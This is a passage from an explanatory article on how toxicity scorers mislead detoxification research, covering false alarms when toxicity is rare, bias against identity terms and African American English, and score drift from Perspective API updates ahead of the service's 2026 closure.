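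The two findings are compatible because an average covers all of a model's outputs, while the texts scoring above 0.75 are a small subset. When a method removes toxic text, both averages fall, but the false alarms remain and make up a growing share of the high scores. In the running example, the observed rate correctly falls from 18.4% to 3.8%, while precision falls from 87% to 21%, even though the scorer's error rates stay the same.

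Rarity alone could explain what Welbl and colleagues saw, but their data don't show that it was the only cause. The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest data filter, and 0.17 when they added the output filter. The correlation may have fallen because the classifier did worse on the filtered models' text, or because nearly all the texts were harmless and little real variation remained to detect. With all three methods combined, the correlation was back at 0.49, which doesn't fully fit either explanation and may reflect how few high-scoring texts that setting produced.

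The way the researchers chose texts for annotation also affects how much the results can support. High scores were so rare after detoxification that a random sample of 300 would have contained hardly any. They therefore sorted the texts into four score bands and aimed to take 35% of the sample from each of the two bands below 0.5 and 15% from each of the two above. This oversampling does not in itself inflate the proportion of false positives among high-scoring texts. Drawing more texts from a band gives a better estimate of how many in every hundred are toxic, but it doesn't change that number. (The correspondence with ordinary output isn't exact, because they sorted by the score of prompt and continuation together and fixed the share of toxic prompts at a quarter.)

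Up to 30% of the annotated texts came from the two upper bands, and this oversampling would badly distort the overall averages if left uncorrected. Welbl and colleagues corrected for it by weighting the ratings, but the weighted averages depend heavily on a few low-scoring texts. If 98% of a model's output falls in the lowest band, about 105 annotated texts represent all of it. A single one of those texts rated toxic by every annotator would raise the estimated true rate by almost a percentage point. Such a sample can show that detoxification worked but can't distinguish a true rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

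The top band also has few texts. It was meant to supply 45 per setting, but it supplied only three when all three methods were combined. The evidence that most high scores are false alarms is therefore weaker for that combination than for the intermediate ones.

### A smaller test with an LLM judge

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with a language model as the scorer. The study compared two methods of editing models' weights to stop the models from complying with harmful requests. FT-M fine-tunes the model on safe responses, while DINM finds where the model's internal activations differ most between safe and unsafe text and changes the weights there. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the responses to 100 test items. For one model, Qwen2-7B, two annotators also labelled every response and resolved their disagreements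 by discussion.

The English results appear below. The paper does not report precision, but it can be calculated from the counts. After DINM, for example, the judge flagged four more responses than the annotators did, and they disagreed on exactly four, so all four disagreements were false alarms.

| Qwen2-7B | Unsafe according to people | Unsafe according to the judge | Agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
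| before editing | 88 | 84 | 96% | 100% |
| after FT-M | 29 | 31 | 98% | 94% |
| after DINM | 3 | 7 | 96% | 43% |

DINM made unsafe responses 29 times rarer by the human count and 12 times rarer by the judge's. Dong and colleagues conclude from the high agreement that their evaluation is reliable, and it did rank the two methods correctly. But agreement was 96% both when every flag was correct and when most were wrong, so an agreement figure is very little help in assessing the flags that remain after suppression.

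The judge need not have become any worse. After DINM, it wrongly flagged four of the 97 safe responses, a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Before editing, only 12 responses were safe, so the same rate would have produced about half a false alarm on average.

This test is much smaller than the one in 2021. Four false alarms in 97 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 1% to 10%, and neither Qwen2-7B nor Gemini 2.0 Flash is a current model. The judge also graded safety rather than toxicity. Dong and colleagues chose Qwen2-7B for the human check because it produced the smallest amount of repetitive gibberish after editing, so the judge's errors on the other models could be quite different.

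A scorer can have high precision even when the trait is rare. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model flagged conversations among software developers as toxic, and an annotator checked 200 of them. Only seven were not toxic, a precision of 96.5%. To reach that precision at a true rate of 1%, a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.80 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%, a hundredth of the rate in the running example. People wrote these conversations, so the result may not carry over to the output of a detoxified model.

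The GitHub paper uses "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that were wrong, which was 3.5%. The term more often means the share of harmless texts that a scorer flags, or 1 − specificity. Reading the figure that way would give a floor of 3.5% and make the scorer look far worse than it was. Readers need to check which meaning applies before putting a published figure into the formula.

### Which comparisons survive

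Rearranging the formula separates the floor from the part that depends on the model:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π.

If the scorer has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the floor and leaves the difference in true rates multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example this factor is 0.77, so a true fall of 19 percentage points appears as a fall of 14.6 points. The scorer ranks the two models correctly if it flags toxic texts more often than harmless ones, which makes the factor positive, and if the samples are large enough to show the difference.

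Percentage reductions are less robust because the floor stays in the denominator. The method in the example removed 95% of the toxic text, but the observed rate fell by only 80%. Toxicity probability doesn't shrink by a constant factor either. In the same example, it truly fell by 77 points, but the measured fall was 38. Readers have a much better chance of working out what happened if a suppression paper reports the toxic fraction before and after, and not just a percentage reduction in toxicity probability. With good estimates of the scorer's error rates, they could also solve the formula for the true toxic fraction.

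All of this assumes that the error rates are the same for both models. When toxicity is rare, even a small difference in those rates can hide a real improvement. Halving the true rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the observed rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. If the suppression method also changes the model's style enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 3% to 3.4%, the observed rate stays at 3.8%.

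## Bias against identity terms and African American English

A scorer's false-alarm rate is an average over many kinds of text, and the rate is much higher for some kinds than for others. Toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to harmless text that names certain groups, such as gay people or Muslims. They also tend to give higher scores to text in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, than to text in White-aligned English (WAE). A sentence can trigger one bias without the other. For example, "I am a gay man" in standard English could trigger only the first, and an AAE speaker's remark about the weather could trigger only the second.

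The two biases have different causes. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) attribute the bias against identity terms to sampling. Much online abuse targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic training examples, even if annotators label every example correctly. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias against African American English to annotation, because crowdworkers who don't know the dialect label harmless text in it as toxic.

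### Identity terms in the training data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) used 127,820 labelled comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

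In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule implies that about 58% of those containing the word "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). For "black", which appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, the share was about 11%, only slightly above the average. A classifier that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity would therefore have been right more often than not on Wikipedia's talk pages. It fails on text that uses the word neutrally because its training data contained too few neutral examples for it to learn the difference. Toxic comments in the data also tended to be short, which probably made errors on five-word sentences more likely.

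Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by putting 51 identity terms into fixed phrases, some harmless ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all [term]"). This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same phrases, any difference in false-alarm rates between terms must come from the terms themselves. However, the phrases are artificial, and the test can't detect bias against a term that isn't on the list.

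An ordinary test of classifier quality can miss this bias. A common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave much higher scores to all comments containing the word "short", toxic or not. The AUC was 0.93 for comments containing "short" and the same for those containing "tall" or "average". When the researchers pooled the comments, it fell to 0.79, because harmless comments containing "short" outscored toxic comments containing the other words. Suppression studies pool all of a model's outputs and usually apply a single threshold, so they are exposed to this error even if the scorer ranks texts well within each group.

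### Dialect in the training labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In AAE the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers don't consider the second toxic. The people who labelled Perspective's training data saw only the text, not who had written it or to whom.

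Sap and colleagues examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from tweets with known locations and census data on who lived there. An "AAE tweet" in these studies is therefore one whose words are typical of places with many Black residents, whether or not its author is Black.

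In both collections, the more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classified 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such WAE tweets. The second classified 26.0% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive as abusive, compared with 4.5% of such WAE tweets.

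Accuracy figures did not reveal the bias. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on WAE tweets (87.5%). Annotators had labelled over three-quarters of that collection offensive, and an even higher share of its AAE tweets, so a classifier could score well on AAE tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive. The second classifier also erred in the opposite direction on WAE tweets, labelling as normal 30.5% of those that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% for AAE.

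These error rates were calculated by taking the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators mislabelled harmless AAE as offensive, the classifier's matching mistakes were counted as correct, and its real false-alarm rate on AAE was higher than 46.3%.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used a broader but less direct test. They trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and ran them on other tweets, from 1.1 million in the "black-aligned" group and 14.5 million in the "white-aligned" group. They repeatedly drew 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share that each classifier flagged. Some of the results:

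| Training collection | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson et al., 2017 | hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson et al., 2017 | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Founta et al., 2018 | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Golbeck et al., 2017 | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |

Black-aligned tweets received the negative label significantly more often in nine of eleven comparisons. The clear exception was the Waseem and Hovy collection's racism label, which this classifier gave to at most 0.3% of tweets in either group.

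The tweets in this test were unlabelled, so flag rates alone can't distinguish false alarms from real differences in how often people wrote abusive tweets. Davidson and colleagues argue that, if anything, they would expect more racist language in the white-aligned tweets. One reclaimed slur appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, so they also compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, doing this for two keywords. In most cases the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference, though two keywords are a crude control.

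The two studies are not fully independent evidence, because they share the dialect model and the two main collections that Sap and colleagues used. In one check that didn't depend on inferred dialect, Sap and colleagues applied their classifiers to tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the first collection labelled tweets by Black authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White authors.

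The evidence on Perspective itself from that period is mixed. In December 2018, Sap and colleagues found that its scores correlated substantially with AAE in the two abuse collections (0.31 and 0.45), but only weakly in a random sample of tweets (0.06). Later, Welbl and colleagues compared tweets that the dialect model had classified as AAE or WAE. Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets and 15.4% of the WAE tweets above 0.5. The weak correlation doesn't rule out a gap this large, because few tweets in a random sample are strongly AAE.

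### What annotators know about the speaker

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE tweets differently if told the tweet's estimated dialect or the author's likely race. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each condition and five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The percentages below are the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

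| Annotators saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| the tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| the tweet and its dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| the tweet and the author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings of potential offence to others. Only information about race significantly reduced the annotators' own offence.

The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, so a classifier trained on labels collected without context learns one of several possible answers. The experiment is weaker evidence about which answer is right, because the additional instructions explicitly told workers that certain words are harmless in AAE, and part of the drop may come from workers following those instructions. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have adjusted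 their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Text from a language model is harder to judge because the model has no race and belongs to no speech community. Welbl and colleagues deliberately left such information out of their annotation instructions. They argue that a model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs even if members of the group can, though they concede that this would be wrong for some applications. On their view, a classifier is right to flag a reclaimed slur that a model generated, but not one that a member of the group tweeted. That argument doesn't extend to ordinary AAE, such as "his ass" for "him", or to a harmless mention of gay people. Researchers have to decide which of these cases should be flagged before they count errors.

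### How the biases distort suppression results

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a classifier from the unfairness that may follow when someone uses it. On a website, a biased classifier may delete harmless comments by or about a minority. In suppression research, it can make one model or one group of prompts look more toxic than another.

Welbl and colleagues found clear evidence of identity-term bias after filtering their training data. In the unfiltered model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. In the most heavily filtered model, it appeared in 30.2% of the continuations above 0.5. The share of continuations above 0.5 that contained "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

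Filtering also reduced the total number of high scores, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a larger number. If the total fell to less than about a seventh of its earlier level, the filtered model produced fewer high-scoring texts with the word "gay" than before. The share most likely grew because filtering removed other kinds of flagged text faster. Not all of these flags were mistakes. In a rough check, one of the paper's authors read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. Even so, a researcher who kept filtering until the remaining flags disappeared would largely be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

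Dialect bias can distort a comparison even when the scorer's error rates never change. Take the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and suppose that the specificity for another dialect is only 0.94. A suppression method reduces the true rate from 20% to 1% in both dialects. The formula for the observed rate then gives:

| True rate in both dialects | Observed rate, specificity 0.97 | Observed rate, specificity 0.94 | Ratio |
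|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 20.8% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 1.8 |

Before suppression, the two dialects look almost equally toxic. Afterwards, the second looks nearly twice as toxic as the first, although there is no real difference. The method also appears to have removed 80% of the toxicity in the first dialect and 68% in the second, when it actually removed 95% in both. A researcher might well conclude from these figures that the method had failed speakers of the second dialect.

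Welbl and colleagues reported a similar pattern when they used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective and had annotators rate 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, unfiltered model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, filtered model | 0.22 | 0.14 |
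| Average human rating, unfiltered model | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Average human rating, filtered model | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective still scored the filtered model's output as clearly more toxic after AAE prompts, but the annotators found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects. Welbl and colleagues conclude that this discrepancy shows the limits of relying on automatic evaluation alone.

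That warning is reasonable, but the numbers don't prove that Perspective's gap is an error. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged, while the human figure is an average over single texts. If every continuation is equally likely to be flagged, 0.22 and 0.14 correspond to flag rates of only about 1.0% and 0.6% per text. A human sample of 100 texts can't detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Given the standard errors, the true human-rated toxicity after AAE prompts could be from about 12 points lower to 8 points higher than after WAE prompts. The prompts could also have caused a real difference, since a model that continues a tweet full of swearing is likely to swear too.

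As in the worked example, the ratio between the dialects grew as toxicity fell, from about 1.4 to 1.6 when converted to flag rates per text. Dialect bias would produce this increase, but so would a filter that worked less well after AAE prompts. The annotators' ratings are one reason to favour bias as the explanation. The annotators saw no gap between the dialects, although they received no information about dialect and the evidence from Sap and colleagues suggests that this should have inclined them to overrate the toxicity of AAE.

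Bias in the scorer can also damage the model, because many suppression methods use a toxicity classifier or its training data. Xu and colleagues found that detoxification hurt models' performance more on AAE and text that mentions minorities than on other text.

### Hate without slurs

Classifiers that rely on surface words can also miss attacks on a group made through insinuation or code words, because the text contains nothing they have learned to treat as toxic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries from four datasets to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All of them missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and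 Muslim people.

The same group can therefore suffer from both errors. A scorer may flag a gay man's description of himself and miss a coded attack on him. If a researcher measures only the average score for texts about gay people, the two errors partly cancel and the scorer looks better than it is.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues cite other research which found that Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. They also cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Recognising implicit hate also takes background knowledge, which the text alone often doesn't supply.

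In a suppression study, missed implicit hate makes a method that removes slurs look better than it is. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, half explicitly and half implicitly, and that a scorer catches 95% of the explicit texts and 20% of the implicit ones. It then correctly flags 5.75% of all outputs. A method that eliminates the explicit texts and leaves the implicit ones reduces this to 1%, a fall of 83%, although the true rate has only halved. False alarms would hide some of this exaggeration, but only because one error would partly offset the other.

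### What Jigsaw's corrections achieved

If identity-term bias comes from a lack of neutral examples, adding some should reduce it. Dixon and colleagues took 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected identity terms and assumed they were all non-toxic, which annotators confirmed for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. For each term, they added enough texts to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the rest of the data within each range of comment lengths. They also trained a control model with the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia texts.

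They measured the bias by adding up, over all terms, how far each term's false-alarm rate lay from the overall rate. The correction took little effort and reduced this sum by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, so most of the measured bias remained. The random texts raised the sum slightly, to 77.7. (The sum for one model with 51 terms could not exceed 51, so these figures presumably combine the ten training runs of each version. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10.) The same sum for missed toxicity fell by 16%, and the AUC on ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

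Two years later, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw built a much larger and more realistic test. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced a set of nearly 2 million human-labelled comments, 450,000 of them also labelled for the identities they mention. The researchers also proposed metrics that compare whole distributions of scores between groups, so the result doesn't depend on a threshold. They applied these metrics to two public Perspective models, one of which Jigsaw had reportedly trained with the earlier correction, and found previously unnoticed biases, some of them subtle.

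Jigsaw also ran a public competition on bias in toxicity classifiers, which Hartmann and colleagues call a rare step for a commercial provider. Unitary trained Detoxify on Jigsaw's competition data, but still warns in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities and says the model may treat swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers on comments from the bias competition, and their models still handled minority identity terms disproportionately badly.

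Jigsaw reduced the bias in its own experiments, but the high-scoring texts that Welbl and colleagues collected in 2021 show that plenty of bias remained in practice. These findings describe particular versions of Perspective, which has changed since. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were, so outsiders can't tell whether the high scores for AAE come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

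Adding neutral examples is a poor remedy for dialect bias because the labels on AAE tweets are themselves in doubt. The method works for "gay" because researchers can find thousands of obviously harmless Wikipedia sentences containing the word. More AAE tweets labelled in the same way by the same annotators would repeat the bias. The annotators would first need to know the dialect, or at least be told about it, as in the experiment by Sap and colleagues.

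### Whether newer scorers share the bias

The strongest recent evidence of bias against identity terms comes from a 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services. All five showed the bias, though OpenAI's and Amazon's did slightly better than the others. The audit did not test language models that judge text by a researcher's own definition.

The closest evidence on how LLM judges treat dialect comes from reward models, which do a similar job, scoring a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) compared reward model scores on paired texts in AAE and White Mainstream English, some translated by machine and some written by people. The scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on AAE, and the mainstream version frequently scored higher. This result isn't comparable to the fivefold difference in false alarms that Sap and colleagues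 found, because a reward model ranks answers by quality and could mark AAE down as sloppy without classing it as toxic.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) suggests that current models have absorbed the underlying prejudice. It tested ten language models from several parts of the world for the adjectives they associate with speakers of different varieties of English. Nine of the ten linked AAE with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. These associations do not necessarily lead to wrong toxicity verdicts, and they might not affect a judge whose prompt clearly defines toxicity.

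None of these studies had a guard model or an LLM judge rate the toxicity of matched AAE and WAE texts, so it is too early to say that the bias has shrunk in such scorers, and nothing here suggests that it has reversed. A researcher can use the prompt to tell a judge about the dialect, as Sap and colleagues told their annotators, which may be an advantage over a classifier. It is uncertain whether the judge would act on that information, because the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of unsafe content changed.

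Researchers can test their own scorer by working with AAE speakers to write the same harmless statements in both dialects, then counting how often the verdict changes. Estimating a false-alarm rate for each dialect takes more work. With separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 6% at the 5% significance level requires about 750 harmless texts per dialect. The comparison by Welbl and colleagues used only 100 texts per setting, though even 750 per dialect is a small number compared with the millions of outputs these scorers grade.

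## Scores that change when the scorer is updated or withdrawn

Researchers can rely on a scorer's measured error rates only while the scorer stays the same. Companies retrain toxicity classifiers and replace language models, often without changing their names. Version drift is a change in a text's scores caused by a change in the scorer.

Even a small change matters when a score is near the threshold. In the toy example used earlier, the highest-scoring continuation scored 0.6 for prompt A and 0.4 for prompt B. Suppose an update to the scorer lowers the 0.6 to 0.45 and all eight texts stay the same. Toxicity probability falls from 1/2 to 0 and toxic fraction from 1/8 to 0, while expected maximum toxicity falls only from 0.50 to 0.425.

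Scores can also differ between two dates for reasons other than an update. An LLM judge usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may give the same text a different verdict the next time. Scoring the texts twice with one version shows how large this variation is. Social norms also change. If a word becomes a slur, people will rate a text that contains it as more toxic than they used to, so the true rate of toxic text rises even though the scorer is the same. If the developer then updates the scorer to catch up, both the norms and the scorer have changed, and researchers would need fresh human ratings of the old texts to tell how much each contributed.

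### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Perspective first scored the texts in RealToxicityPrompts before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to the service again. The number of prompts above the 0.5 threshold had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%. The text of both the preprint and the final conference paper gives 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

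Rescoring also changed the scores of texts far from the threshold. Each quarter of the score range had held 25,000 full sentences, but after rescoring the lowest held 48,600 and the highest held 5,228. The average score of the prompts fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Perspective's scores for narrower attributes changed too, and those for threats and severe toxicity changed more than the main toxicity score.

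The drift also affects how researchers sort their results, because the protocol reports toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. Most papers take this grouping from the scores published in 2020, even when they have just scored their own model's outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore compared three ways of computing the metrics:

1. Use the published scores for prompts and outputs.
2. Score the outputs again but keep the old prompt scores, which is the usual practice.
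3. Score the outputs and the prompts again.

Moving from the first version of the scorer to the second lowered the measured toxicity of the tested models, and moving from the second to the third raised it, especially on toxic prompts.

The rise happens because rescoring moves some prompts to a different group, while the outputs keep the same scores. Suppose three prompts have continuations with maximum scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the old prompt scores class the first two prompts as toxic. The toxic group then averages 0.65 and the non-toxic group 0.2. If rescoring moves the middle prompt into the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.8 and 0.35.

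Pozzobon and colleagues call the second method incorrect because it mixes two definitions of toxicity, and they warn that it makes models look less toxic than they would under a single definition. That is true of the absolute figures, but the method is less of a problem for comparing models. If one version of Perspective has scored all the outputs, and all the models received the same prompts, the old prompt scores only determine which prompts count as "toxic". The third method uses a smaller group of more toxic prompts, so its higher figures don't mean that the models became worse.

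### Changed rankings

HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models, was more exposed to drift because its maintainers added models over time and scored each one's outputs only when they added it. In April 2023, about six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models then in the benchmark. By their count, the fraction of outputs scored as toxic on toxic prompts had changed for 13 models. This led to 24 changes in rank, because a model that moves past others also changes their positions.

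The scores of the most recently added models did not change. Random variation would have affected old and new models alike, so this is good evidence that the other changes came from version drift.

The paper's full results also show what happens when the prompts are rescored. The figures below are toxic fractions on toxic prompts.

| Model | Published | Outputs rescored | Outputs and prompts rescored |
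|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 (OpenAI) | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| text-babbage-001 (OpenAI) | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.146 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| YaLM (Yandex) | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.223 |

When only the outputs were rescored, text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd (the least toxic model is first), and text-babbage-001 rose from 32nd to 27th. With the prompts rescored as well, text-curie-001 would share 27th place and text-babbage-001 would be 34th. YaLM's toxic fraction went up, so the newer Perspective did not score everything as less toxic.

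These jumps in rank came from fairly small changes in score. Many models in the lower half of the table had toxic fractions between 0.08 and 0.11, so a fall of 0.017 was enough to gain 12 places. The least toxic models hardly moved. The list of the ten least toxic models was much the same before and after, but text-curie-001's position relative to its neighbours changed.

HELM's figures also can't be compared directly with those of papers that follow the original protocol, even if both used the same version of Perspective. HELM uses the score of the first section that Perspective picks out in a text, while the original protocol uses the score of the whole text. HELM also counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once.

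### Why copied baselines favour the newer method

A paper on a new suppression method usually compares it with older ones, and the easiest way to do this is to copy the older scores from an earlier paper. The old and new scores are comparable only if the scorer has stayed the same.

Suppose a 2020 paper reported that Perspective flagged 10% of an unmodified model's outputs, and later updates to Perspective reduced the number of flags by 46%, as they did for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. A new team scores its own method's outputs and finds 5.4% flagged. If the team compares this with the 10% copied from the 2020 paper, its method appears to have removed almost half of the toxicity, even if its outputs are word for word the same as the unmodified model's. This comparison favors the newer method because Perspective's scores have mostly fallen. An update that made the scorer stricter would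 put it at a disadvantage.

Pozzobon and colleagues found a probable example in UDDIA, a 2022 method that adjusts a model's word choices as it writes to reduce toxicity and social bias. The UDDIA paper had taken its baseline results from a 2021 paper on DExperts, another detoxification method. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts from both papers, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A major conference had accepted the UDDIA paper only a couple of months earlier, and they found no announcement by Jigsaw that would explain such a large drop.

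The older methods' scores fell too, some by more. To compare the methods, Pozzobon and colleagues placed each one on a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring method to 1 for the highest. On expected maximum toxicity, UDDIA moved up this scale by 0.11, so it looked worse relative to the others than in its own paper. Further training on non-toxic text moved down by 0.15. One would expect these shifts if the 2021 baselines were scored with a version of Perspective that gave higher toxicity scores than the one used for UDDIA's own results. Nobody outside Jigsaw can confirm this, because the company doesn't publish version numbers.

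If researchers score all the methods' outputs with one version of the scorer, drift does not affect the comparison. The size of the effect they find can still depend on which version they use, because an update rarely moves all scores by the same amount.

### Updates that correct real mistakes

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective. In 2020, the sentence "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87, apparently because the classifier treated the name of an Indonesian cement works as a sexual term. In 2023 it scored 0.01. A sentence fragment about an Indian maker of internet-connected devices fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Changes in social norms can't explain these drops, since the text was inoffensive in 2020 too.

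Other updates caught language that the old version had missed. The score for a prompt calling some people "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Several of the largest increases involve swear words that are inside longer words or have a letter masked by an asterisk. Jigsaw researchers published a design for a new Perspective in 2022 that reads text character by character, which may be why the service got better at recognising these words. But recognising more swearing can also raise the scores of text that isn't toxic. The score for a fragment saying that some people "have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, although it insults nobody.

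These examples are the most extreme changes in each direction, so they are a poor guide to the roughly 10,000 prompts that dropped below the threshold. Pozzobon and colleagues found that those prompts often contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". Jigsaw may have reduced the bias against identity terms, or the newer version may have missed some racist text that the older one caught. The study included no human ratings of these prompts, so it can't show whether Perspective became more accurate overall.

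Results from before and after a scorer update are not comparable, even if the update only makes the scorer more accurate. Suppose the scorer from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, is used to test a method that reduces the true rate from 20% to 1%. An update then raises the scorer's specificity to 0.99 and leaves its sensitivity unchanged.

| | Observed rate before suppression | Observed rate after suppression | Apparent reduction |
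|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18.4% | 3.8% | 80% |
| New version | 16.8% | 1.8% | 89% |

The new figure of 89% is closer than the old 80% to the true reduction of 95%. The update lowered the observed rate by about a tenth before suppression but by more than half afterwards, because false alarms make up most of the flags once toxicity is rare. A method measured with the new version would therefore seem to beat an equally good method from an older paper, even if both papers had scored their own baselines properly.

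Pozzobon and colleagues ask providers to number their versions and tell users when these change, but they don't ask Jigsaw to stop correcting mistakes. Jigsaw announced updates on a mailing list, where it also said that it couldn't notify users of every update and that scores might change without notice. Hartmann and colleagues likewise accept that new slurs and coded language make retraining necessary. They object that users could not request an earlier version or look up what had changed.

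### What the closure of Perspective ends

Until Perspective closes, researchers can repair an outdated comparison by rescoring the old texts with it, provided that someone kept them. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues, who were still collecting scores in late August 2026, give the same date. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no direct help with moving to another service.

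The service has in effect already closed to some researchers, because Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and higher quotas in February 2026. A team limited to one request per second would need 29 days to score one model's 2.5 million continuations under the full RealToxicityPrompts protocol.

Hartmann and colleagues have built an archive to preserve some of Perspective's scores before the service is withdrawn. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent Perspective about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets and obtained scores for 5,897,618. Most of the texts that failed were in unsupported languages, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts, nearly two million comments from Jigsaw's own bias research, and data released with several papers on detoxification and steering. For each text it records six scores (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult,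 profanity and threat) and the time of the request. It doesn't include the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets. Some of those datasets consist of social media posts that may no longer be available.

Researchers can use the archive to compare the 2026 scores for RealToxicityPrompts with those from 2020 and 2023, a comparison that Hartmann and colleagues leave to others. Researchers can also run a new classifier on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's.

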